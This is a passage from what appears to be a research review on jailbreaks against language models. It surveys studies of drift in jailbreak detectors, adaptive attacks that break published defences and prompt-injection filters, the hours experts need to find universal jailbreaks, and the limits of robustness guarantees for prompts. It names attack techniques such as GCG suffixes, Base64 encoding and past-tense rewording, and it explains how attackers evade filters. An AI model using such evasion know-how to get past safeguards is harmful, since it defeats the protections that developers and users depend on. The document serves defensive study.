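Attackers may change their methods slowly enough for a defender to keep up. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month's data to detect jailbreaks, then tested it on the remaining nine months without updating it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

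The researchers next tried self-training. Each week, they used the current detector to label the new prompts, then trained the next one on those labels and all earlier data. No one corrected the labels after the first month. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, weekly self-training reduced the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, and retraining with correct labels did no better.

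Self-training was less reliable when it started with fewer labels. When the researchers labelled only the first week's prompts and allowed 1% false alarms, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never updated. The initial labels have to be good enough for the detector to label most later prompts correctly.

Piet and colleagues make two assumptions that limit what these results show. One is that the right label for a prompt never changes, even though the mix of prompts does. They call the change "concept drift", but under this assumption it is covariate shift. The assumption is reasonable for their dataset, which mostly contains templates designed to work with any harmful request. It would be less reasonable if a developer changed its rules about what the model may answer, because self-training would keep producing labels based on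 the old rules.

The other assumption, that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, matters more. Self-training works only if last week's detector can recognise most of this week's jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on two automated attacks that were absent from their dataset. Among prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 14% of those made with GCG, the suffix method, and 10% of those made with the other attack. If attackers sent 1,000 such GCG prompts, the detector would miss about 860, compared with three at a miss rate of 0.3%. The next round of self-training would then use the missed prompts as examples of harmless text.

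How the researchers built the dataset also partly explains the slow change in the jailbreaks. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from just 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random and gave each a different harmful request. Half the time, a template's chance of selection depended on its total votes, and half the time on how quickly it was gaining votes.

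An average template therefore appears about 39 times, and the detector often receives templates from earlier weeks. Vote totals also tend to change gradually. This is a sensible way to simulate casual users who copy a popular jailbreak, but not someone trying to beat the detector. The 2023 attackers may have responded to changes in ChatGPT, but not to a detector that didn't exist yet.

Piet and colleagues built a second system that relies less on how a jailbreak looks. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, the system separates the jailbreak text from the request, tries the text with ten other harmful requests, and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the answers. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of those from the other automated attack. But on the main dataset it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2%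 of all jailbreaks at the same rate. The second system also examines a prompt only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so it is better suited to discovering new attacks than to blocking them.

### Defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who were trying to beat them. Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. The researchers tailored automated attacks to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

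Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting mistakes by an automated judge. The human attackers collectively succeeded in every case tested. In a smaller comparison, they succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

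Two of the defences add instructions to the prompt to keep the model on its intended task. Attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The defence and the type of task stayed the same in these comparisons, so the change of attack must account for most of the increase, which is far larger than the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% in Piet and colleagues' data.

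Another defence relied on keeping a check secret from the attacker. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Secrecy helped somewhat, but much less than the designers must have hoped, which supports Hardt and colleagues' doubts about relying on it.

Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will "inevitably be out of distribution", because people can always invent more of them. This is almost certainly true relative to a fixed set of test prompts. But for the defences that add instructions, they found no measurable difference in the types of attack that worked with and without the defence. Attackers apparently needed new prompts of the same types, so a developer who sorted attacks by type might have seen little change in the mix, even as the failure rate rose from almost zero to almost 100%.

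As we noted for past-tense requests, this can happen when an attacker picks the most effective prompts of one kind. In the choice between narrow and broad training, the model's 5% failure rate on A would therefore hold only for the A prompts attackers used before they began adapting.

The study measured whether attackers could break each defence, not how much effort it took. Nasr and colleagues assumed large budgets, as security researchers usually do. For the filters, they also gave the attack access to the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service might hide. A defence that delays an attacker by several days could be useful and still fail this test. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can be useful in spite of failing, because they can stop unsophisticated attackers.

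### Learning from a few examples

Attackers seldom start from scratch. Piet and colleagues searched a collection of forum prompts for a few phrases typical of jailbreaks and found 318 candidates, of which 223 were general-purpose jailbreaks. If new attacks reuse parts of old ones, a defender may need only a few examples to stop many attacks.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with six attack strategies, including ciphers, gradual conversations and prompts refined by another model. Their most successful method began with one example of each strategy. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations of each, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned a filter on these variations and on ordinary user prompts, and set its threshold so that it would block no more prompts overall than before.

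The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new prompts that used the same version of a strategy, and by a factor of more than 15 for versions that the filter had not seen, such as a different cipher. Much of this reduction came from training on the generated variations. Averaged across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it also trained on the full set of variations.

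These results fit the distribution-shift account fairly well, because protection was strongest for prompts like those in the training data and weaker for less similar ones. But Peng and colleagues designed the unseen versions themselves, before they trained the filter, so no one was searching for its mistakes. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might find ways to exploit it. Reused parts can also combine in ways that are hard to anticipate. In Shida and colleagues' experiment, attacks worked much better together than separately.

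Rapid response also requires someone to notice the first attacks. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds 1,000 times a day and the developer needs two days to find it and update the filter. Attackers get 2,000 harmful answers before the update. If the update cuts their success by a factor of 15, they then get about 67 a day. That would be a great improvement for spam, but not if a single answer could help someone build a weapon. Peng and colleagues likewise expect the approach to work best when each failure does little harm.

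### How long it takes to break current safeguards

If attackers usually succeed in the end, the effort they need is more informative than whether they can succeed. The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured this effort for several companies' models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. But for some kinds of harmful request, one model took experts about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier.

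In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports that the time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' work on safeguards, not to greater intelligence. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models don't automatically become safer or less safe as they get larger.

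These times correspond roughly to the cost of changing an input in strategic classification, except that a universal jailbreak, which works for many different requests, takes effort to discover but little to reuse. If it takes 7 hours to find and people then use it for 1,000 requests, the search time averages about 25 seconds per request.

Attacks on the best-defended models still took only hours in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the strongest defences. The institute's researchers later developed a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

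OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the next models, describes a much larger effort to find attacks before release. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 AI chip. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, adds a defence and tests again, a process similar to the one Peng and colleagues propose.

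The models could still be jailbroken. According to Penligent's summary of the system card, the UK institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive inside information about the safeguards, so ordinary attackers would probably need longer.

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the company argues that an attack would become exponentially harder if each exchange needed its own jailbreak. The time required would grow only linearly, since 100 jailbreaks that take an hour each would take 100 hours. But the risk of detection can compound. If each exchange carries a 5% chance that OpenAI closes the account, the chance of completing 100 exchanges is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. An attacker with many accounts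 could still try again.

Most of the reported improvement in GPT-5.6 came from systems around the model, including classifiers that monitor its activations and can stop an answer. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but also inconvenience legitimate users. When OpenAI tested Sol without all of these systems, against attackers who adapted over several turns, the model did about as well as its recent predecessors.

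OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI also checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier tests and ran new automated searches. The increase in refusals is large, but it is weak evidence of how long Astra would hold out against an expert trying to break it. The UK institute's measure of hours of expert effort would be a better guide.

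## What distributionally robust optimization proves

Hours of expert effort show how long a model withstood the people who tried to break it. A guarantee would also have to cover attacks that nobody has tried. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) offers such guarantees by training a system to do well on the worst distribution in a set specified in advance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Herbert Scarf is usually credited with starting the field. In 1958, he studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

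### The worst case over a set

Let $z = (x, y)$ be an input with its right answer, and $\ell(\theta; z)$ the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$. For refusals, we can set the loss to 1 when the model gives a harmful answer and 0 when it doesn't, so that the expected loss is the failure rate. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)]$ under a single distribution $P$. DRO instead solves

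$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; z)],$$

where the ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that the model should be ready for. (The symbol sup means the maximum, or the limit that the values approach if there is no maximum.)

The choice between training on attack A alone and training on both A and B was a small problem of this type. Broad training had the better worst case when attackers could use any mix. But if $\mathcal{U}$ contains only mixes with at least 80% A, the worst case for narrow training is $0.8(5\%) + 0.2(60\%) = 16\%$, compared with 20% for broad training, so DRO favors narrow training. Changing the ambiguity set is therefore enough to change which training is optimal, even with the same models and attacks.

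Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and an adversary picks $Q$ after seeing the decision. The guarantee therefore covers adaptive attackers, as long as the prompts they send have a distribution in $\mathcal{U}$. By definition, the expected loss under any distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ cannot exceed the maximum over $\mathcal{U}$. The difficult parts are choosing $\mathcal{U}$, computing the maximum and estimating it from limited examples.

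### Measuring a shift by how far probability moves

A common way to build an ambiguity set is to include every distribution within some distance of $P$. The Wasserstein distance treats two distributions as piles of sand and measures the work needed to turn one pile into the other. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much sand to move from each place to each other place. If $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two places, then

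$$W_p(P,Q) = \inf_\pi \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(x,x')^p]\big)^{1/p}, \qquad W_\infty(P,Q) = \inf_\pi \; \max_\pi \, d(x,x'),$$

where inf means the smallest value over all plans that turn $P$ into $Q$. $W_1$ is the average distance that the sand travels under the best plan. $W_\infty$ depends only on the longest journey, ignoring any that carry no sand, so a limit on $W_\infty$ caps how far every grain may move. A limit on $W_1$ lets a few grains travel a long way if the rest stay nearly still.

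### When an attacker and a shift are the same thing

Research on adversarial examples usually gives the attacker a limit for each input. The attacker sees $x$ and may replace it with any $x'$ within distance $r$, while the right answer $y$ stays the same. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that the expected loss against this attacker equals the worst expected loss over a $W_\infty$ ball:

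$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le r} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big] \;=\; \sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

They apply the $W_\infty$ limit separately to the inputs that share each right answer, so that moving probability can't change what the right answer is. The proof has two halves:

1. Take any attack that moves each input by at most $r$, and let $Q$ be the distribution of the altered inputs. Pairing each input with its altered version gives a transport plan in which nothing moves more than $r$, so $Q$ lies in the ball. The attacker therefore can't do more damage than the worst distribution in the ball.
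2. Take any $Q$ in the ball. Some transport plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving anything more than $r$. An attacker can use this plan as a set of instructions, choosing a replacement for each $x$ at random in the proportions that the plan gives. The altered inputs then have distribution $Q$, so the worst distribution can't do more damage than the attacker.

The second half skips a technical step. The definition of $W_\infty$ guarantees only that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a plan whose longest move is at most $r + \varepsilon$. Pydi and Jog use a compactness argument to obtain a plan whose longest move is at most $r$.

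The theorem also needs conditions on the loss. With a very irregular loss, the worst value within distance $r$ of $x$ may not have a well-defined average. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, avoid this by assuming that the loss is continuous or takes only finitely many values. The finite case covers a loss that only records whether the model gave a harmful answer. Pydi and Jog need the loss only to be measurable and non-negative, because they define the attacker as picking replacements at random according to a measurable rule. They also assume that inputs lie in a separable Hilbert space, which is true of images represented as lists of numbers.

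### A worked example

Suppose half of all inputs lie at 0 on a line and half at 10, and the model fails on any input from 1 to 2. Without an attacker, it never fails. An attacker who can move each input by up to 1 can move those at 0 to 1, where the model fails, but can't move those at 10 below 9. The worst failure rate over the $W_\infty$ ball of radius 1 is therefore 50%.

The $W_1$ ball of radius 1 limits only the average distance that inputs move, which can be at most 1. Moving half the inputs from 0 to 1 contributes $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to that average. The remaining 0.5 allows a further $0.5/8 = 6.25\%$ of the inputs to reach the failure region by moving from 10 to 2, a distance of 8. The worst failure rate is therefore 56.25%.

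| Ambiguity set | Worst failure rate, radius 1 | Worst failure rate, radius 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $W_\infty$ | 50% | 0% |
| $W_2$ | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| $W_1$ | 56.25% | 55% |

At radius 0.9, the attacker with a limit on each input can't cause any failures, yet the $W_1$ worst case is still 55%. Pydi and Jog, and separately Khim and Loh, prove that the worst case over a $W_p$ ball is never lower than over the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius. A $W_1$ bound therefore also holds for an attacker with a limit on each input, but in this example it is at least 55 percentage points too high. For linear classifiers, Khim and Loh likewise find that the Wasserstein approach is too conservative when a good robust classifier exists.

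The looser set could still be right for some threats. A group with a fixed amount of time might leave most requests unchanged and spend weeks on a few, which is closer to a limit on the average.

The same theory can prove that no model will do well. Pydi and Jog show that, for a classifier with two classes, the lowest possible error against a bounded attacker depends only on a transport cost between the classes. The lower the cost of matching one class with the other, the higher the unavoidable error. For example, if an attacker can turn a harmful request into exactly the prompt a history student would send, no rule based on the prompt alone can refuse the attacker and answer the student. The attacker in their theorem alters inputs from both classes, whereas a jailbreaker disguises only the harmful ones, so the minimum error they derive would be too pessimistic for jailbreaks.

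### Charging the attacker for each change

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for neural networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit whose response has a sharp corner. Training on the worst changes that a search finds can help, but it gives no guarantee, because the search may have missed worse ones.

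Sinha and colleagues replace the limit on the attacker's changes with a price. If changing $z_0$ to $z$ costs $c(z,z_0)$, and the attacker pays $\gamma$ per unit of cost, the most that the attacker can gain from $z_0$ is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_z \big[\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z,z_0)\big].$$

The cost is typically the squared distance between the inputs, and it is infinite if the right answer changes. It follows from the definition that $\ell(\theta;z) \le \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0) + \gamma\,c(z,z_0)$ for every pair of inputs. Averaging this over the cheapest plan that turns $P$ into $Q$ gives

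$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z)]$$

for every $Q$ that the attacker can reach at an average cost of at most $\rho$. Any price gives a valid bound. When the loss and the cost are continuous, the lowest of these bounds equals the true worst case.

In the example on the line, let the cost be the plain distance and $\rho$ be 1. An input at 0 is worth $1-\gamma$ to the attacker and an input at 10 is worth $1-8\gamma$, or nothing if these are negative. At a price of $1/8$, the bound is

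$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 0.5625,$$

which is the $W_1$ answer from before. (The loss jumps at 1 and 2, so the continuity condition fails, but the bound still matches what the attacker can achieve.)

Penalizing changes to the input can make the worst change easy to find. Sinha and colleagues call a loss smooth if its gradient with respect to the input changes at most $L$ times as fast as the input does. If the penalty's weight $\gamma$ is larger than $L$, the weighted penalty curves upwards faster than the loss can, so the loss minus the weighted penalty has a single peak. Moving the input uphill in small steps then finds the peak quickly. Training alternates between finding this worst change for an example and adjusting the model to do better on it, which takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

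A large penalty $\gamma$ also limits the attacker to small changes. If the loss near an input is linear with slope $g$ and the penalty is $\gamma$ times half the squared distance, the attacker's best move has length $g/\gamma$, so doubling $\gamma$ halves the move. This is why Sinha and colleagues guarantee only small to moderate robustness.

### What the certificate guarantees

The bound above involves the true distribution $P$, but a developer has only $n$ examples from it. Sinha and colleagues prove that, for a bounded loss and with high probability over the draw of the examples,

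$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) + \varepsilon_n,$$

where $W_c(Q,P)$ is the lowest average cost of turning $P$ into $Q$. For a smooth loss and a high enough price, the developer can calculate the first two terms on the right. They then limit the expected loss on new data, even after an attacker has shifted the data by any means within the budget. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the model is safe on any particular input, because it limits an average.

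The error term $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows, but increases with the complexity of the model. Ignoring constants, it is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a model with $d$ parameters. With 8 billion parameters and a million examples, this is about 89, which is useless for bounding a failure rate that can't exceed 1. Sinha and colleagues warn that their bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. They suggest applying the duality formula directly to a set of test examples, which removes the error term but limits the conclusion to shifts of those examples.

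The researchers tested the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, using a small network with smooth units in place of ReLUs. It was at least 99% accurate on unaltered images. It matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against changes too small to notice, but did worse against large ones. When the researchers plotted the certificate against the measured worst-case loss, it was nearly tight around the level of robustness reached in training. However, the guarantee was incomplete even on this simple task, because the plotted certificate left out the error term and the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images.

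### Sets that only reweight the data

Another family of ambiguity sets limits how much more or less common each input can become, instead of how far it can move. An $f$-divergence averages some convex function $f$ of the density ratio $w = q/p$, with $f(1) = 0$:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(w)].$$

Choosing $f(w) = w\log w$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also equals $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w]$. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to inputs outside the support of $P$.

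To find the worst distribution with $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le \varepsilon$, we can again replace the limit with a price, $\lambda$. Let $Q^*$ be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each input by $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ and then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$Q^*(z) = \frac{P(z)\,e^{\ell(\theta;z)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives, for any $Q$,

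$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The last term is never positive, and it vanishes when $Q = Q^*$. The left side is therefore at most $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$. Adding back the price of the whole budget and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives the worst case:

$$\sup_{\text{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

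With $n$ training examples, the expectation becomes an average, and the formula is called log-sum-exp because it contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Training on it gives example $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, so the examples with the highest loss count most. The weights are nearly equal when $\lambda$ is large and concentrate on the worst few examples when it is small. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula to reweight adversarial examples in training language models.

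In the invented safety-tuning mix from earlier, 99% of requests are plain, with a 1% failure rate, and 1% are past-tense, with a 60% failure rate. If we treat each kind of request as a single input whose loss is its failure rate, such a set with a KL limit of about 1.61 lets the adversary raise the past-tense share to 50%, for a worst-case failure rate of 30.5%. A limit of about 4.61 or more allows a mix made up entirely of past-tense requests, for a worst-case rate of 60%.

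No KL limit, however large, raises the worst case above 60%. The attack in that example succeeded 70% of the time, but it lies outside every KL ball around the tuning mix because it included encoded requests, which the mix lacked. A Wasserstein ball can include inputs that never occurred in the data, which is why Sinha and colleagues prefer it for unseen inputs. Some other $f$-divergences also allow new inputs. Total variation distance, for instance, lets an adversary move a fixed share of the probability to any input.

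### Choosing the set for prompts

The equivalence theorem shows that the descriptive claim is exactly true for an attacker limited to a stated set of changes. Each of the attacker's strategies produces a distribution in the ball, and every distribution in the ball comes from some strategy. Distance matters in the proof only because it determines which changes are permitted. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (Zhu, Zhang and Evans, 2020) proves a version for classification errors that works with any measure of distance between inputs. The two-part argument would also hold for prompts if the permitted changes were, for example, all misspellings of up to three characters or all translations into ten named languages.

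However, $P$ in the theorem is the distribution of requests before the attacker disguises them, which may differ from the distribution of prompts in safety tuning. So the theorem doesn't show that an attack is far from the tuning data. The theorem also assumes that the right answer stays the same when the prompt changes, which was doubtful for some past-tense questions.

The theorem also does not support the causal claim, because its two sides are equal whatever makes the model fail. A gap in coverage and a conflict between objectives could produce the same loss on the same prompts. If an attacker resends unchanged requests, the radius is 0 and the ball contains only $P$. Including this attack would require changing the loss instead of the distribution, for example by counting a request as a failure if any of 1,000 attempts succeeds. The worst-case loss could then be high without any shift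 in the prompts.

DRO gives a bound on the failure rate that holds if real attacks stay within the chosen set. Testing can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the most successful jailbreak found, because a failed search doesn't rule out a better attack. A set of small misspellings might give a low bound, but it would exclude past-tense requests and role play. Including every possible prompt would avoid such gaps, but if one jailbreak worked for every request, the worst-case failure rate would be 100%. A useful set for language has to lie between these extremes, and DRO does not specify how to choose it.

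## Why the guarantees do not carry over to prompts

The Wasserstein guarantees depend on a measure of distance between inputs. For images, researchers normally pick a radius too small for people to see the change, so they can be fairly confident that the right answer stays the same. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, point out that this limit has no counterpart for prompts, because a reader can notice any change to a text.

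### Distance between prompts

A simple distance for text is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one prompt into another. Harmless questions are enough to show the difficulty:

| Change | Edits | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "How do people make bread?" to "How did people make bread?" | 2 | Nearly the same |
| "How do people make bread?" to its Base64 encoding | 35 | The same |
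| "How do I kill a process?" to "How do I kill a princess?" | 2 | Changes from help to refusal |

Killing a process means stopping a running computer program. Counting words instead of characters doesn't help, because replacing "process" with "person" changes only one word.

A ball of radius 2 therefore includes the change of tense, but also a change that turns an innocent question into a dangerous one. The ball needs a radius of 35 to include the Base64 version. At that radius, any prompt of up to 35 characters can become any other, because the attacker can replace every character.

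The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker never changes the right answer. But a developer who could tell whether any two prompts have the same right answer would already have an almost perfect test for harmful requests.

If the ball is too wide, the best robust model may refuse everything. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and that answering a harmful request costs $C$ times as much as refusing a harmless one. In a wide enough ball, the attacker can rewrite the harmful requests so that they have exactly the same distribution as the harmless ones. A model that refuses a share $r$ of these prompts then has an expected loss of

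$$(1-r)\,\pi C + r\,(1-\pi).$$

This is lowest when $r$ is either 0 or 1. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, refusing everything is optimal once $C$ exceeds 999. Developers might well think that helping someone build a weapon is more than 999 times as bad as one needless refusal.

However, the calculation wrongly assumes that a rewritten request always calls for the same response as the original. If an attacker rewrites a request for bomb-making instructions as a question about bread, the attacker gets a bread recipe, but the formula counts this as a failure because the original request called for a refusal. Kuhn and colleagues explain that researchers turned to DRO partly because preparing for the worst input in a set can be too conservative for practical use, and a very wide ball brings that problem back.

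A defender of the approach can reply that edit distance is the wrong measure. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. A ball in this embedding space might include the past-tense and encoded versions of a request but exclude the princess example.

This reply is circular if the embedding comes from the model under attack. Zhao and colleagues' detector, which used Llama 2 7B's own activations, classified 58% of successful persuasive rewordings as harmless. In the space of those activations, these attacks lie closer to harmless prompts than to harmful ones, so a small ball around the harmful requests would probably miss them. Training also changes the embedding, so a radius chosen beforehand may cover different prompts afterwards.

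A separate embedding model avoids this circularity, but the guarantee then also depends on the chatbot responding similarly to any two prompts that the embedding model places close together. A small embedding model that can't decode Base64 may place an encoded request far from the original, even though the chatbot can decode it.

### Reweighting can't reach a new prompt

A KL ball needs no distance between prompts. If $P_n$ gives equal weight to $n$ training examples, and $Q$ gives example $i$ the weight $q_i$, then

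$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_n) = \sum_i q_i \log(n q_i) \le \log n.$$

With 100 examples, putting all the weight on one of them gives a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, while putting any weight on a new prompt makes the divergence infinite. Every finite limit above 4.6 therefore gives the same worst case, which is the highest loss among the 100 examples.

Zhang and colleagues use a log-sum-exp loss to reweight adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. It worked best with a KL limit of around 0.1. With 100 examples, this lets the weight of a single example rise from 1% to only about 8%. Larger limits made the model less robust, perhaps because training concentrated on too few examples.

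The method can still help in practice. On Mistral 7B, the average attack success rate was 44% after adversarial training without reweighting and 21% with the better of the method's two versions. On Zephyr 7B the rate fell from 23% to 12%, but the model's score on 40 harmless queries also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. The KL bound can't explain the gains, because it covers only the training examples and the researchers tested on other prompts. Any protection on those prompts came from the model's ability to generalise, which the theory doesn't cover.

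Another option is to widen the support, as Hu and colleagues try to do by training on an approximation of natural language. A total variation ball also allows new prompts, but if one prompt always causes a failure and the adversary may move 20% of the probability to it, the worst-case failure rate is at least 20%.

### A bound for unfamiliar data

Research on domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another, offers a bound that doesn't require shared support. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) prove it in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules that a model could learn for deciding whether to refuse, and let $\epsilon_P(h)$ be the error rate of rule $h$ on prompts from $P$. Then

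$$\epsilon_Q(h) \le \epsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how differently two rules can disagree on the old and new data:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_P[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_Q[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|.$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error, $\epsilon_P(h^*)+\epsilon_Q(h^*)$, that any single rule $h^*$ in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. The proof compares $h$ with this best rule. On the new data, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the old data by at most half the divergence. On the old data, at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities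 gives the bound.

Now let $P$ contain plain prompts and $Q$ their Base64 versions. One possible rule is to refuse every prompt, and another is to refuse only encoded ones. The two disagree on every plain prompt and on no encoded prompt, so the divergence is 2 and half of it is 1. The upper bound on the error rate is then at least 100%, which makes it useless. A language model could surely learn both rules, since Luo and colleagues could separate encoded from plain text almost perfectly using only the mix of characters.

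An imperfect separation can still make the bound too loose to be useful. If two rules disagree on 95% of the old prompts but only 5% of the new ones, half the divergence is at least 0.9. For a model with a 1% error rate on plain prompts, the bound on its error rate on the new prompts would then be at least 91%.

A model may still resist an attack when the bound is useless. French is as easy to tell from English as Base64 is, yet translation attacks never succeeded on five of the six models in Ren and colleagues' comparison. Because the bound is equally uninformative for successful and unsuccessful attacks, it can't help a developer decide which formats need attention.

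One response is to restrict $\mathcal{H}$ to rules that use only features shared by plain and encoded prompts, such as the topic of the request. The divergence may then be small. But if those features also make an encoded harmful request look like a plain harmless one, no rule in $\mathcal{H}$ will have low error on both, and $\lambda$ will be large. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labelled examples of the new prompts, so a developer would need examples of the attack before computing the bound for it.

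### The loss in the bound is not the harm

Even a valid and tight bound limits only the loss a developer has chosen to measure. A nurse and a poisoner might send the same question about a lethal dose, so the prompt alone doesn't determine how harmful an answer would be. If more poisoners start asking it, the expected harm rises even if the question is no more common. An ambiguity set that varies only the distribution of prompts misses this change. Su and colleagues acknowledge that cultural, legal and social norms affect what counts as harmful, although their theory sorts every topic into harmful or harmless.

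Judges' errors create a further gap between measured loss and actual harm. Suppose a certificate guarantees that a judge will flag no more than 5% of answers. If the judge never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the harmful answers, the true failure rate could be 10%. If an attack produces harmful answers of a kind that the judge always misses, the true rate could be 100% while the measured rate is zero. The distribution with the highest measured loss may therefore not be the one that leads to the most harm.

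### Proofs that some prompt will work

The failure of these bounds doesn't rule out better ones. However, other theorems suggest that a guarantee covering every possible prompt may be impossible, and these theorems hold whether or not the attack differs from the safety-tuning data.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved one:

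$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

Safety tuning may make $\alpha$ tiny, but a prompt $s$ changes the odds of the bad part to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}.$$

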